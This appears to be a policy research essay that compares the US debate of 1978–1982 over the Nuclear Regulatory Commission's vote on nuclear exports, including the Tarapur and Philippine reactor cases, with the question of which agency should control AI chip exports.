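No agency outside the President's control can refuse an export of AI chips. Americans have argued before about whether such an agency should be able to refuse exports of reactors and uranium, most intensely between 1978 and 1982. Some wanted an independent regulator to check the executive branch's export decisions. Others thought a safety regulator should concentrate on safety and leave exports to the President's departments. A third camp, still active in Congress, thinks too many agencies share the work and wants one agency or one White House official in charge. Writers on AI have mainly taken up this third view. Hardly anyone has made the other two arguments about chips, so applying them there is mostly inference.

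### The case for an independent check

When the Senate debated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in February 1978, Charles Percy, a Republican from Illinois, accepted that the executive branch would lead on nuclear exports but wanted "a strong independent check" on its decisions. He warned that the departments, "in their zeal to achieve their own institutional interest", might overlook the danger of spreading nuclear weapons. Dircks (1981), the NRC's most senior staff official, quoted the speech in a memorandum to the commissioners, *Prospective Changes to U.S. Non-Proliferation Policy*, as evidence of what Congress had expected of them.

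Percy's argument was about the departments' motives, not their expertise. The State Department wanted good relations with the buyers' governments. The Energy Department was a seller, because the government then did all the uranium enrichment that the United States sold abroad. An official who wanted to please an ally or keep a contract could sincerely want to prevent proliferation and still give the buyer the benefit of the doubt.

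Congress had also just lost its own means of supervising nuclear exports. For three decades the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses, had done this work, and the executive branch had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its nuclear activities. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its duties among several others. The 1978 Act, which Congress passed a few months later, sent exports that the NRC refused to the President and then to Congress.

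The Act also required Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to study the results after three years. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) contains the fullest defense of the NRC's vote. The commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, so GAO expected export procedures to "evolve" under them instead of changing abruptly with each new administration. It thought the commissioners were less likely than the departments to sacrifice long-term non-proliferation aims to short-term politics. It also denied that the NRC was making foreign policy, since the NRC only checked whether an export met requirements Congress had written.

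The argument from continuity is fairly strong. With five seats and one term ending each year, a President normally needs about three years to replace a majority of the commissioners, but can replace a cabinet secretary at once. Critics considered the same turnover continual and unpredictable, and poorly suited to fuel contracts that run for decades. Their concern was justified at least for vacancies, since the NRC had only four members in April 1978 when it deadlocked over a shipment of fuel to India.

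GAO's own findings show two weaknesses in its case. The NRC relied mainly on the executive branch for information about buyers and did not see all the intelligence. NRC officials told GAO that the summaries they received were sufficient, but they could not easily have known what the summaries left out. The NRC also checked only part of the trade, since it had no vote on technology transfers or dual-use items. If Percy was right about institutional interest, his reasoning applies to those decisions too.

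GAO recommended that the Energy Department publish notice of the technology transfers it approves and report them to Congress, but did not propose giving the NRC a vote on them. It did want the NRC to take over decisions on the government's own non-military exports of nuclear material. The Energy Department had been approving those exports itself, which was a clear conflict of interest.

Dircks's memorandum shows how an independent regulator can become involved in making the policy it is supposed to check. In April 1981 the new Reagan administration was reviewing non-proliferation policy, and Dircks wanted the commissioners to ask the State Department for a part in the review. He conceded that the executive branch had more expertise and broader legal authority. But he argued that if it "imposed" a new policy without explaining it first, the commissioners might question the policy when applications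 arrived, and licenses would take longer. The advice was practical, but commissioners who help to shape a policy may find it harder to refuse an export made under it.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. But when Altman argued for a licensing agency before the Senate in 2023, he was discussing powerful models, not chip exports. No published proposal seems to give an AI regulator a vote on chip exports.

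Percy's reasoning would support a commission for chip exports. BIS, which defends the H200 sales to China partly on commercial grounds, changed its policy on them within weeks of the President's announcement. A commission with staggered terms probably could not have changed policy so quickly. Whether that slowness is an advantage depends on one's view of the sales.

GAO's reply about foreign policy would be harder to apply to chips. Because Congress had given the NRC definite criteria, the NRC could say that it was only applying the law. Congress has written no comparable criteria for chips, and the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS set most of the standards by regulation. An AI commission that voted on chip exports under current law would have to decide for itself which exports were too dangerous, and so would be making policy, as critics accused the NRC of doing. An independent commission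 would therefore need criteria from Congress to vote on chip exports without making policy itself.

### Safety at home, exports to the President

The case for taking exports away from the NRC gained most of its force from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost coolant and partly melted. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission recommended that Congress remove from the NRC any duties unrelated to safety. In January 1980 a separate inquiry group under Mitchell Rogovin specifically recommended moving export licensing to the State Department or the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Either agency would consult the NRC on safety.

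The argument for moving export work out of the NRC is that a regulator has limited time and attention, and the commissioners themselves had to spend some of theirs on foreign assurances and safeguards agreements. GAO objected that neither inquiry had offered any analysis showing that the NRC would regulate reactors better without that work. This is a serious omission, because the rest of the argument depends on that claim.

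Three of the five NRC commissioners agreed with the two inquiries. In February 1980 the chairman, speaking for this majority, urged the White House budget office to include the transfer in a reorganization plan that Carter was preparing. The majority said that exports took up a substantial amount of the commissioners' time and diverted staff from domestic safety. They also said the NRC's expertise in exports was too narrow to justify the expense.

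The other two commissioners disagreed, calling it "at best misleading" to connect failures of domestic reactor safety with the regulation of exports. They said the NRC had always had enough time for safety but had taken too relaxed a view of its responsibilities. If they were right, giving up export regulation would have freed some time without changing the attitude that led to the failures.

Both groups were describing their own workplace, and neither seems to have measured anything. GAO's findings favor the dissenters somewhat, since a small office with no reactor safety duties handled most export licenses. But staff numbers are weak evidence of how much attention the five commissioners gave to the few cases that reached them, which were the hardest. GAO acknowledged that the safety argument was hard to refute or support. By the time GAO reported, one commissioner's term had expired and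 the remaining members appeared evenly divided.

Carter's final plan left export licensing with the NRC. The NRC's *Possible Elimination of Nonsafety Responsibilities*, an entry in its record of the work that followed Three Mile Island, notes that the commissioners in 1980 considered the transfer a "prudent course", that Congress never enacted it, and that nobody had asked their successors for an opinion. The proposal lapsed before anyone settled whether it was right. Congress has since gone the other way. A provision in the U.S. Code's *International nuclear export and innovation activities* directs the NRC to coordinate all its work on import and export licensing.

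In 1982, a House bill would have extended the NRC's authority to buyers' requests to pass American nuclear goods on to a third country. Nunzio Palladino, the new chairman, replied for the NRC (1982) that more export work could dilute the commissioners' attention to health and safety, and might not be in the national interest. But he also noted that such requests raise almost the same issues as the original exports, and that Commerce already controlled both for non-nuclear goods. Those points favored having one agency decide both. Congress left the authority with the Energy Department.

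Safety was only part of the case against the NRC's vote. GAO asked seventeen specialists to review its draft, and most of the fourteen who replied wanted the NRC out of export licensing. They weren't a neutral sample, and one of them complained that GAO relied too heavily on people from the nuclear industry and others who shared the industry's views. The objections to the NRC's role still deserve an answer, especially the one about foreign policy.

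Promises the President or the State Department made to another government did not bind the NRC if they touched on the legal criteria for a license. An American negotiator could therefore offer fuel to a foreign utility but could not guarantee its delivery. Some of the specialists thought that removing the NRC from export decisions would do more than any other visible step to restore foreign confidence. They also thought that if anyone was to oversee the President's decisions, it should be Congress. This seems the most principled argument for removing the NRC, since voters can vote out members of Congress but not commissioners.

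*Role of the NRC in export licensing*, an article in the Atomic Energy Law Journal, proposed a compromise in which the NRC would advise on exports but have no veto. The NRC could then spend its time on domestic work that was within its expertise and also mattered abroad, such as regulating reprocessing and nuclear waste.

GAO answered the objection that commissioners could dictate foreign policy by pointing to the President's power to override a refusal, which Carter had used in June 1980 to send fuel to India. GAO thought foreign buyers noticed the NRC mainly because it acted last. Most delays arose earlier, in the executive branch, and buyers would transfer their complaints to whichever agency made the final decision. The override does answer the objection about foreign policy, but it doesn't help a negotiator much, because a buyer who has to wait for a refusal, an executive order and sixty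 days of congressional review has good reason to look for another supplier.

Some of the specialists also doubted that the NRC was competent to judge the "common defense and security" of the United States, because its staff knew reactors rather than nuclear weapons. GAO replied that the work did not require expert knowledge of weapons, and that it had found no case in which the NRC could not analyze what it needed to. This reply is convincing for most of the criteria, which concern whether a buyer has given certain assurances. It is less convincing for the general finding that an export would not harm American security, which the NRC had to make for itself with incomplete intelligence.

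In AI policy, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework comes closest to this position. The senators did not explain why they kept licensing and export controls separate, so the arguments have to come from the nuclear debate. The foreign policy objection looks stronger for chips, because a commission that could refuse licenses for the H200 could have undone a policy that President Trump had announced himself.

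The objection about competence looks weaker. Staff who test AI models for dangerous abilities would probably know better than BIS's licensing officers what a buyer could do with a given amount of computing power. A new regulator might still do well to stay out of exports for its first few years, while it is hiring staff and writing its basic rules, because urgent license applications could easily displace slower safety work.

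### One agency or one coordinator

Shortly after the commissioners' request in 1980, Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service set out three ways to reassign the NRC's export work. Congress could create a small independent agency for export control, or give the work to an autonomous unit inside another regulatory agency or to one of the executive departments that already took part in licensing. Only the last option would have reduced the number of agencies involved.

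Donnelly's small independent agency is still an interesting idea because it would have met the main demands of both sides in the dispute over the NRC. Percy's argument justifies an independent body, but not having that body inspect reactors as well. The commissioners who wanted to concentrate on safety could have done so. The drawback would have been one more agency, with its own staff and jurisdiction to defend. Congress could likewise give a vote on AI chip exports to an independent body other than the AI safety regulator.

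GAO also outlined an alternative in which an executive department would handle licensing and Congress would review the largest or most sensitive sales, as it does with weapons. The arms export law of the time required the President to report proposed sales of defense articles or services worth $25 million or more, and gave Congress thirty days to object by concurrent resolution. Two years later, *INS v. Chadha* undermined this model too, for the same reason it weakened Congress's power over nuclear exports.

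The companies that sell reactors have made the most sustained case against divided control. *Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012), a study for the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, compared the American system with those of Russia, Japan, South Korea and France. Most of these rivals had a single licensing agency. In Japan, for example, the trade ministry handled every application. In Russia, the export control service ran the process, with technical advice from Rosatom, the state nuclear company. An American exporter faced several sets of rules, written decades apart by different agencies, and an interdepartmental review that the study called a "bureaucratic maze".

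The study is strongest on resources. Each agency that licenses exports needs trained staff and a system for tracking applications, and a small program may have neither. Commerce processed thousands of applications and had an electronic filing system. The Energy Department had no such system, and its Part 810 office had three people, all with other duties. A single agency could have assigned staff according to the number of applications.

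But the comparison proves less about the number of agencies than the industry hoped. The study counted four American licensing agencies, but one was the State Department, which licenses military items such as technology for nuclear submarines, so a seller of civilian reactors deals with three. Many of the foreign exporters were owned by the governments that licensed them, which presumably made approval easier under any arrangement. France allowed about nine months for an application. Glasgow and colleagues also objected to the public's right to seek a hearing on an NRC license, which they found in none of the other countries, but people who want an independent check would count that right as an advantage.

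Later proposals have been more modest. In *Part 810 Reform*, a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Bowen (2017) proposed keeping the existing agencies but changing how they worked together. Bowen asked the White House for an executive order on nuclear technology transfers, modeled on the 1995 order that governs Commerce's licenses, with deadlines for each agency and a procedure for settling disputes. The Energy Department would also create a fast track for lower-risk activities in countries with good non-proliferation records. A company could go ahead if the department did not reply within, say, 45 days and any necessary foreign assurances had arrived, whereas under the 1978 Act an agency's silence never counts as consent.

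Bowen took several ideas from the NRC, which sorts exports by importance and sends only some to the commissioners or the executive branch for review. The Secretary of Energy had to sign even minor authorizations. This complicates the case for a merger, because the independent regulator handled routine exports better than the department did. The industry's current request is also limited. The Energy Department has since adopted a fast-track procedure, and in *Export Control Reform* the Nuclear Energy Institute asks it to extend that procedure to more transfers of lower-risk technology.

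Other reformers would leave the agencies alone and appoint someone in the White House to coordinate them. The National Security Council had a director of nuclear energy policy from about 2012. Schneidmiller's *White House Urged to Keep NSC Nuclear Energy Policy Position* describes the job as reportedly at risk by May 2016, when four nuclear organizations wrote to the National Security Adviser, Susan Rice, to defend it. They credited the director with "creating coherence in U.S. policy on civil nuclear issues". *To Outcompete Russia and China, the US Needs a Nuclear Czar*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues for a similar post on the ground that Russia and China use reactor sales to tie other countries to them for decades. The 2016 letter shows the weakness of such a post, which any President can create or abolish without Congress.

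In 2025 four senators, two from each party, tried to give the idea some backing in law. The U.S. Senate's *International Nuclear Energy Act of 2025* (2025), which James Risch introduced with Chris Coons, Mike Lee and Martin Heinrich, called for a White House office under a Director for International Nuclear Energy Export Policy. The director would coordinate export policy across the government and see that the necessary agreements and trade controls were in place for important markets. This provision was a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that does not bind the President. A second, binding provision set up a Nuclear Exports Working Group of senior officials to write a ten-year trade strategy with export targets for every two years.

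The bill became law as part of the annual defense act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The law kept the ten-year strategy and, as Morgan Lewis' *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Creates Holistic Strategy* (2025) explains, the working group. It apparently dropped the White House office, which does not appear in the U.S. Code's *International nuclear energy*, where the definitions no longer mention the director either. Congress also specified that the Act does not affect the NRC's authority. After forty-five years of complaints about fragmentation, Congress added a coordinating group but did not change how licensing powers are divided.

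The new group's main task is to sell more reactors. Under the Senate bill, it was to consult private industry on the strategy. The final law added experts in nuclear security and risk reduction, "as appropriate", which is a small safeguard. Officials with export targets to meet will have a reason to press the licensing agencies for quick approvals. Coordination can reduce duplicated work, but a coordinator whose job is to promote exports isn't neutral about restricting them.

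### The Atomic Energy Commission as a model for AI

The AEC is the obvious precedent for a merger because it held promotion, safety and export licensing together until 1975. Several writers on AI have drawn lessons from it, most directly Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age*, which they published in The National Interest in 2025, argues that a country facing a great-power rival and a disruptive technology needs "a centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages commercial development. Their model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies into nuclear power under a single federal regulator. They credit this framework with decades of safe and secure American leadership.

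Congress broke up the AEC twenty years after the Act that de La Bruyère and Picarsic praise, partly because the agency had conflicting jobs. Several agencies therefore shared control for most of the period in which they claim success. Their history can't show that one agency works better than several, and if anything it suggests that American nuclear power could succeed without the AEC.

Their argument is more persuasive if "centralized" means federal instead of state. The federal government kept its authority over reactor safety when Congress abolished the AEC, and companies still deal with one national standard. Federal and state authority over AI is already in dispute. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers whether the Atomic Energy Act might apply to AI and what that would mean for the states. Under the Act's "born secret" doctrine,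 certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside or outside the government. An AI model that could produce such information might therefore already be a federal matter.

The immediate cause of this debate was SB 1047, a California bill with provisions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Critics said that states should not handle national security. They may well have been right, but that doesn't mean one federal agency should do everything. The federal government could exclude the states entirely and still divide the work between an AI safety regulator and BIS.

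James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and less government, drew the opposite lesson in an opinion article for The Hill. He was answering a proposal that the government own AI infrastructure and let private companies operate it, as the AEC had done with nuclear plants. He called the AEC a "cautionary tale" because, he argued, it put bombs ahead of electricity and held back private invention. He wanted light regulation and market-driven experiments. His argument is about public ownership and does not settle which agency should license exports.

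A writer in The Spectator Australia preferred electricity as a regulatory model to the AEC, which supervised every use of atomic energy. Governments regulate electricity through its uses in particular industries. Applying that model to AI in the United States would probably mean several safety regulators, such as one for medicine and another for aviation, with BIS still in charge of chips. Control would then be more divided than it is for nuclear power.

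Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, stands somewhere between these positions. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), he says the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly", but that AI policy could still benefit from institutions the Energy Department inherited from the wartime bomb project. That would be a reason to give the department a larger part in testing AI, but not to give it control of chip exports as well.

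### Where the views disagree about facts

The three camps disagree partly about how much freedom a President should have in foreign trade, which evidence can't settle. GAO ended its review by calling the choice a "judgment call" for Congress. But the camps also make different factual assumptions, and several of these can be tested against the nuclear record.

Percy's independent check is justified only if the NRC's vote changed something, for example by stopping exports or by leading the departments to prepare their cases more carefully and ask buyers for better assurances. If Presidents overrode the refusals that mattered, the critics are right that the vote caused friction for little benefit.

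Most commissioners in 1980 assumed that a regulator with fewer duties would protect safety better. Whether separation has protected safety at home depends partly on how separate the NRC is. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that President Trump's 2025 executive orders reduced the NRC's independence by giving the White House budget office oversight of its rules and requiring faster licensing. If a President can do that, the continuity that GAO valued in export decisions is also less secure than it looked in 1981.

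Supporters of a merger have to show that having several agencies causes delays and lets transfers escape oversight. Applications can also be slow because a buyer won't give assurances or officials disagree about the policy, as they apparently did over the replacement for the AI diffusion rule.

All three camps would also need to know how closely chips resemble nuclear goods. Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, treats nuclear technology as one of several precedents for AI, along with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear model in its title. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, argues that enforcement would be fundamentally different from that of earlier dual-use controls because it is hard to verify what AI developers are doing.

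The choice of agency depends most on whether officials can separate the goods that matter for safety from the rest, as they can separate reactor vessels from pressure gauges. If nobody can do this with chips, Congress would have to give an AI safety regulator a say over nearly all advanced chip exports or over none.

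## What the nuclear safety regulator's vote on exports changed

The hardest test of Percy's independent check was over fuel for the Tarapur power station in India. The NRC failed to approve the fuel in 1978 and again in 1980, and President Carter authorized it both times. GAO's 1981 review of the system described no other case in which an export had gone from the NRC to the President. Neither vote worked as a veto, but the 1980 refusal made the administration defend the sale in both houses of Congress and accept conditions on half of it.

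### Fuel for Tarapur, 1976 to 1979

In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the fuel for India's two reactors at Tarapur for thirty years, and India promised to use no other fuel in them. Export licenses for the fuel were routine until March 1976, when three environmental groups asked the NRC to let them contest two of the licenses. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmentalists Attack NRC's Nuclear Fuel Export Licensing* (1976) called this the first challenge to an export in more than twenty years of atomic licensing. The groups pointed out that India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

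The NRC ruled that the groups had no right to a trial-type hearing, but it held a public hearing on the policy questions that July. The groups raised 110 factual questions at the hearing, and the State Department needed extra time to answer them. That summer Commissioner Victor Gilinsky also wrote the first recorded dissent against an export license, for a reactor in Spain, and then dissented over a small shipment to Tarapur. Some public scrutiny therefore began before the 1978 Act, when Congress had given the commission little guidance on how to judge exports.

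The next Tarapur application came to a vote on 20 April 1978, six weeks after the Act became law. The NRC's four members split two to two. Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, who opposed the license, were worried about the wording of India's promises. Successive Indian governments had said that India's obligations under the agreement depended on a continuing supply of American fuel. Congress had just ordered that supply to stop within two years unless India accepted "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear facilities. India had always refused them. Once the fuel stopped, India might consider itself free to extract plutonium from the American fuel it already had by reprocessing it. The two commissioners could not see how promises that might lapse so soon met the Act's conditions.

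A week later, Carter authorized the export of 7,638 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. In his message to Congress (American Presidency Project, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*), he said he had "the highest confidence" that India would keep its commitments. He argued that Congress had allowed time for negotiation and that a refusal would make India less likely to accept full-scope safeguards. The House voted 227 to 181 against a resolution to block the export, and the Senate did not vote.

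In March 1979 the NRC approved another shipment itself. John Ahearne, who had since joined the commission, voted for the license because the Indian government of Morarji Desai had turned away from nuclear weapons. Gilinsky and Bradford dissented again. In an opinion reprinted with *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* (Bickwit, 1980), a memorandum by the NRC's general counsel, they pointed out that the NRC had referred only one of more than a hundred major applications to the President. They argued that under the 1978 Act the NRC could not really deny an export, but could only say whether the application met the conditions and leave the wider judgment to the President and Congress.

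The delay left the Hyderabad factory that made Tarapur's fuel without enriched uranium. The factory had run out in December 1978, three months before the license, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### The dispute over the grace period

By May 1980 seven more Tarapur applications were waiting, two for fuel (about a year's supply each) and five for replacement parts. The executive branch had recommended the first fuel license in March 1979. The NRC sent questions about India's nuclear program, got answers in July, and asked in August what a change of government in India meant for the case. The State Department took almost nine months to reply. In the meantime, Indira Gandhi returned to power and declined to rule out more "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and the Act's two-year grace period ended on 10 March 1980.

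The State Department and the NRC disagreed about whether Section 128's requirement for full-scope safeguards covered India's two fuel applications. It applied to any application filed after 10 September 1979, and to any earlier application under which the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. India had filed both applications before the September date. The State Department read "would occur" as the shipping date the applicant had reasonably planned, which was before March, while the NRC read it as the date the fuel would actually leave.

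Bickwit called the State Department's position "not defensible". He argued that Congress had meant American supply to end on a fixed date, and that the State Department's own witness had objected to this in 1977 as a "guillotine". He also pointed to a 1975 application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa, which was still waiting for the executive branch's views. If the State Department was right, the NRC could license that export five years later without full-scope safeguards, because the applicant had once expected to ship in time.

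The example is persuasive, but the law was less clear than Bickwit suggested. Another NRC legal office had studied the same wording in March for a shipment to Spain and found the question "extremely close". It thought the commissioners could legally adopt either reading, though it slightly preferred the one with a firm deadline. The Senate committee's report also slightly supports the State Department's position, since it said the extra six months were for applications filed in good faith when shipping took a long time.

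On 16 May the commissioners voted 4–0 to send all seven applications to the President. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) found that the fuel failed the full-scope requirement. It also found that none of the applications met the other conditions, because India's assurances still depended on American supply. Ahearne changed sides because the circumstances that had persuaded him in 1979 no longer held. Desai had left office and the talks had made no progress. The commissioners wrote that their order "should not be read as a recommendation one way or the other" on the exports.

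The fifth commissioner, Richard Kennedy, missed the meeting but said he would have voted the same way. He wanted the fuel to be exported and said he would support a presidential order, so his opinion is the clearest sign that the commissioners were applying the law rather than choosing a policy. He also thought the whole procedure was a mistake, because foreign governments expected the United States to speak with one voice and would instead hear "a cacophony".

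### Carter's order

On 9 May, before the NRC voted, a State Department official said publicly that the President was prepared to authorize the export if the NRC did not act favorably. Gilinsky complained that this ignored the NRC's views on section 128 "without regard to what these views might be". He said that if the President wanted to exempt India, the Act let him do so openly beforehand and ask the NRC to consider only the remaining conditions. Gilinsky also saw no hurry, because he understood that Tarapur had enough fuel to run until the beginning of 1983.

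The White House asked the Justice Department whether section 128 limited the President too. *The President's Authority to Order Export of Special Nuclear Material* (1980), the department's opinion of 6 June, concluded that the section bound only the NRC. The President had to make only the finding the Act requires for an override, and did not have to decide who was right about the grace period. The department treated the conditions in section 127 the same way, and noted that NRC commissioners, including Gilinsky and Bradford, had said the conditions did not bind the President. This seems the natural reading, because an override would be useless if the President had to apply the test the application had just failed.

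Carter signed the order on 19 June. It covered 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and the replacement parts. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement and so released India from its promise not to reprocess the fuel. He argued that supplying the fuel would keep inspections and American controls in place and strengthen relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He also thought the applications did fall within the grace period, so his order would not set a precedent for exempting other countries.

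India's promises depended on American fuel. The NRC concluded that the promises were therefore inadequate, while Carter concluded that the United States had to keep supplying the fuel. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, told the Senate committees that Carter's position amounted to giving in to blackmail. Tarapur's spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India would consider itself free to use that plutonium when the agreement ended in 1993. On his view, each shipment gave the United States a few years of control but added to the plutonium it would later lose control of.

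### The votes in Congress

Senators had begun hearings the day before Carter signed. In the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), Abraham Ribicoff called the case the "first test" of the 1978 Act, and John Glenn, its main sponsor in the Senate, said approving the export would make it very hard to refuse any other country. Percy, who had asked for a strong independent check two years earlier, was undecided. Edmund Muskie reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* (1980) that even Glenn was "torn two ways" and that the Senate would probably not block the export.

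That was optimistic. On 10 September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 8–7 to disapprove, the Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* reported, and the House committee did the same. Muskie had meanwhile been negotiating with the Senate committee's chairman, Frank Church. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (Muskie, 1980) records three promises that Church asked for and Muskie gave in writing:

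- the administration would hold back the second of the two fuel shipments until Tarapur needed it;
- it would consult Congress before letting that shipment go;
- it would not send the shipment at all if India exploded another nuclear device.

The House voted 298 to 98 against the export on 18 September. Blocking it required both houses to disapprove, but on 24 September the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let it proceed. Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published history of the period.

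### What the refusal achieved

None of this would have happened if the NRC had issued the licenses. Congress could block an export that the President had authorized over the NRC's refusal, but the Act gave it no similar power over an export that the NRC had licensed. Under the executive branch's reading of section 128, the exports didn't need a presidential exemption, which Congress would also have reviewed. By rejecting that reading, the NRC stopped the administration from using a favorable interpretation of the law to avoid a vote. This is the best evidence for Percy's view. The NRC could do this without knowing more about India than the State Department did, because its lawyers didn't work for the President.

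The refusal also led the administration to explain its position more fully in public. The State Department had defended its view of the grace period to the NRC in a single sentence, but by the June hearings it had given the Senate a legal analysis. Carter had to explain to Congress why he was sending fuel to a country that refused full-scope safeguards, and senators could use the commissioners' published objections.

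Delay is harder to count as an achievement. The Senate voted more than three months after Carter's order and eighteen months after the executive branch first recommended one of the licenses. The State Department caused about half of that wait by taking so long to answer the NRC's August questions.

Muskie's promises to Church may have had more effect than the votes. It is unclear whether India ever received the second shipment. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the fuel supply, as India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of India's parliament. ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes the arrangement as a way around American law. So the cut-off that Congress wrote into section 128 eventually ended direct American supply, but Tarapur kept running and India did not have to accept full-scope safeguards.

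The dispute over the spent fuel also continued. In 1984 India still maintained that it could extract the plutonium and, after 1993, use it for any purpose, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984). Carter's first order had not achieved its aim, since two more years of talks did not bring India closer to full-scope safeguards. His second order preserved the existing controls for a while. Nobody can know whether refusing the exports would have worked better, and Carter's fear that India would then reprocess the fuel was reasonable.

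### Referrals since 1981 and the *Chadha* ruling

Carter's two orders are the only well-documented uses of the override. By the time of GAO's report, no President had used the separate power to take an application away from the NRC because of delay. Nobody seems to have published a count of the applications the NRC has refused or referred since then. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the vote had become a formality or that the State Department had learned to get firmer assurances from buyers before recommending a license.

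The reasoning of *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 ruling against congressional vetoes, applies to the resolutions Congress voted on in the Tarapur cases. Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948* (1980) lists the Senate measure as a concurrent resolution, the form of veto that the ruling put in doubt. Carter had objected to this kind of veto when he signed the 1978 Act, and repeated the objection in both Tarapur messages. The Justice Department avoided the subject in its June opinion.

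The Tarapur votes show how much difference *Chadha* probably makes. In 1980 opponents of the export needed a simple majority in each house and fell just short in the Senate. If Congress now had to pass a law over the President's veto, the 75% House vote would still be enough, but with 94 senators voting, opponents would need 63 votes, 17 more than they had. Church could extract promises from Muskie because the administration might lose. A President who needs only a third of one house has much less reason to bargain, so the NRC's refusal would now lead to a weaker review than Congress intended, although Congress could still hold hearings and the President would still have to give reasons.

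The same problem would arise if Congress gave an AI regulator a vote on chip exports and copied the nuclear override. Most of the NRC's influence over Tarapur came from what Congress could do after a refusal. Tarapur is only one case, but it suggests that Congress would need to design the procedure after a refusal as carefully as the vote itself.

### The Philippine reactor

Ten days before the Tarapur order, the NRC decided a case that bears more directly on its role as a safety regulator. Westinghouse wanted to export a 620-megawatt reactor to Napot Point, on the Philippine island of Luzon. The site was on the flank of a volcano, Mount Natib, with three more volcanoes within ninety miles. It was also about twelve miles from the American naval base at Subic Bay and forty from Clark Air Force Base, which together had some 32,000 American service members. In 1978 an IAEA safety mission had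 called an eruption of Mount Natib "a credible event" that the reactor's designers should take into account.

The conditions in section 127 are about bombs and theft. But another part of the Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to license an export that would endanger American security or "the health and safety of the public." The Act doesn't specify which public, and on 6 May 1980 the NRC decided that the phrase meant people in the United States and that it had no jurisdiction over dangers to Filipinos. It thought it had discretion to consider the American bases in the Philippines, but chose not to. It considered the effects on American territory and on the oceans and atmosphere, relying mostly on general studies, and concluded that even a meltdown would have an "extremely small" impact there. It then issued the license.

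The commissioners had differed over both the result and the reasons for it. Kennedy and Joseph Hendrie wrote the main opinion. Gilinsky agreed with the outcome because he thought a reactor's safety depended largely on its managers and operators, whom the NRC could not supervise abroad. Ahearne wanted a limited review of the danger to American interests in the Philippines, and abstained on the license. Bradford voted against it. He accepted that the NRC could not guarantee safe operation, but thought it should therefore give the buyer the best advice it could at the outset about the site, the design and the local regulator. Even he would have refused a license on such grounds only in an extraordinary case.

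Environmental groups led by the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that the NRC could not find the export harmless without examining the site and the design, and that it had to prepare an environmental impact statement. The court upheld the license in March 1981. One of the three judges took no part, and the other two agreed on little except the result, according to the opinions in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981).

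Judge Wilkey thought the Act was unclear, so he relied on its purpose. Congress wanted the United States to be a predictable supplier, and a long inquiry into a foreign site would drive buyers elsewhere. Such an inquiry would also replace the Philippine government's judgment about its own territory with an American one, as that government had argued to the court. He thought dangers to the bases were a matter for the President and the departments that advised him. But under his reading, the NRC could still consider safety abroad, and in unusual circumstances could refuse a license because of it.

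Judge Robinson voted for the license reluctantly. He rejected the idea that a safety review would apply American law in a foreign country, because the licensing took place in the United States. He could not understand why the first reactor near American bases in such an earthquake-prone region was not an unusual circumstance. He also thought it "inherently wrong" that only the State Department had done an extensive technical evaluation, when Congress had given the NRC the job because of its scientific expertise. But Congress had not clearly told the NRC to do more, so Robinson deferred to the NRC. He agreed that the environmental statement was unnecessary, mainly because the NRC's staff thought one would take two years and Congress wanted export decisions quickly.

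The court therefore allowed the NRC to license the reactor without considering health and safety in the Philippines, but neither judge forbade it to consider them. The NRC chose not to, which was consistent with its position in 1976, when it told the Tarapur petitioners that safety inside India was not its responsibility. Gilinsky's argument about operators has some merit, but good operators cannot fully make up for a dangerous site or a defective design, and the NRC was better placed than the State Department to notice either problem.

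This weakens the argument that an AI safety regulator should have a say over chip exports because it understands dangerous systems. The NRC had a vote and the relevant knowledge, but in this case it made little use of that knowledge. No source draws this lesson for AI, but it seems to follow that Congress would have to state which harms abroad, and to whom, the regulator must consider.

### The time that exports took

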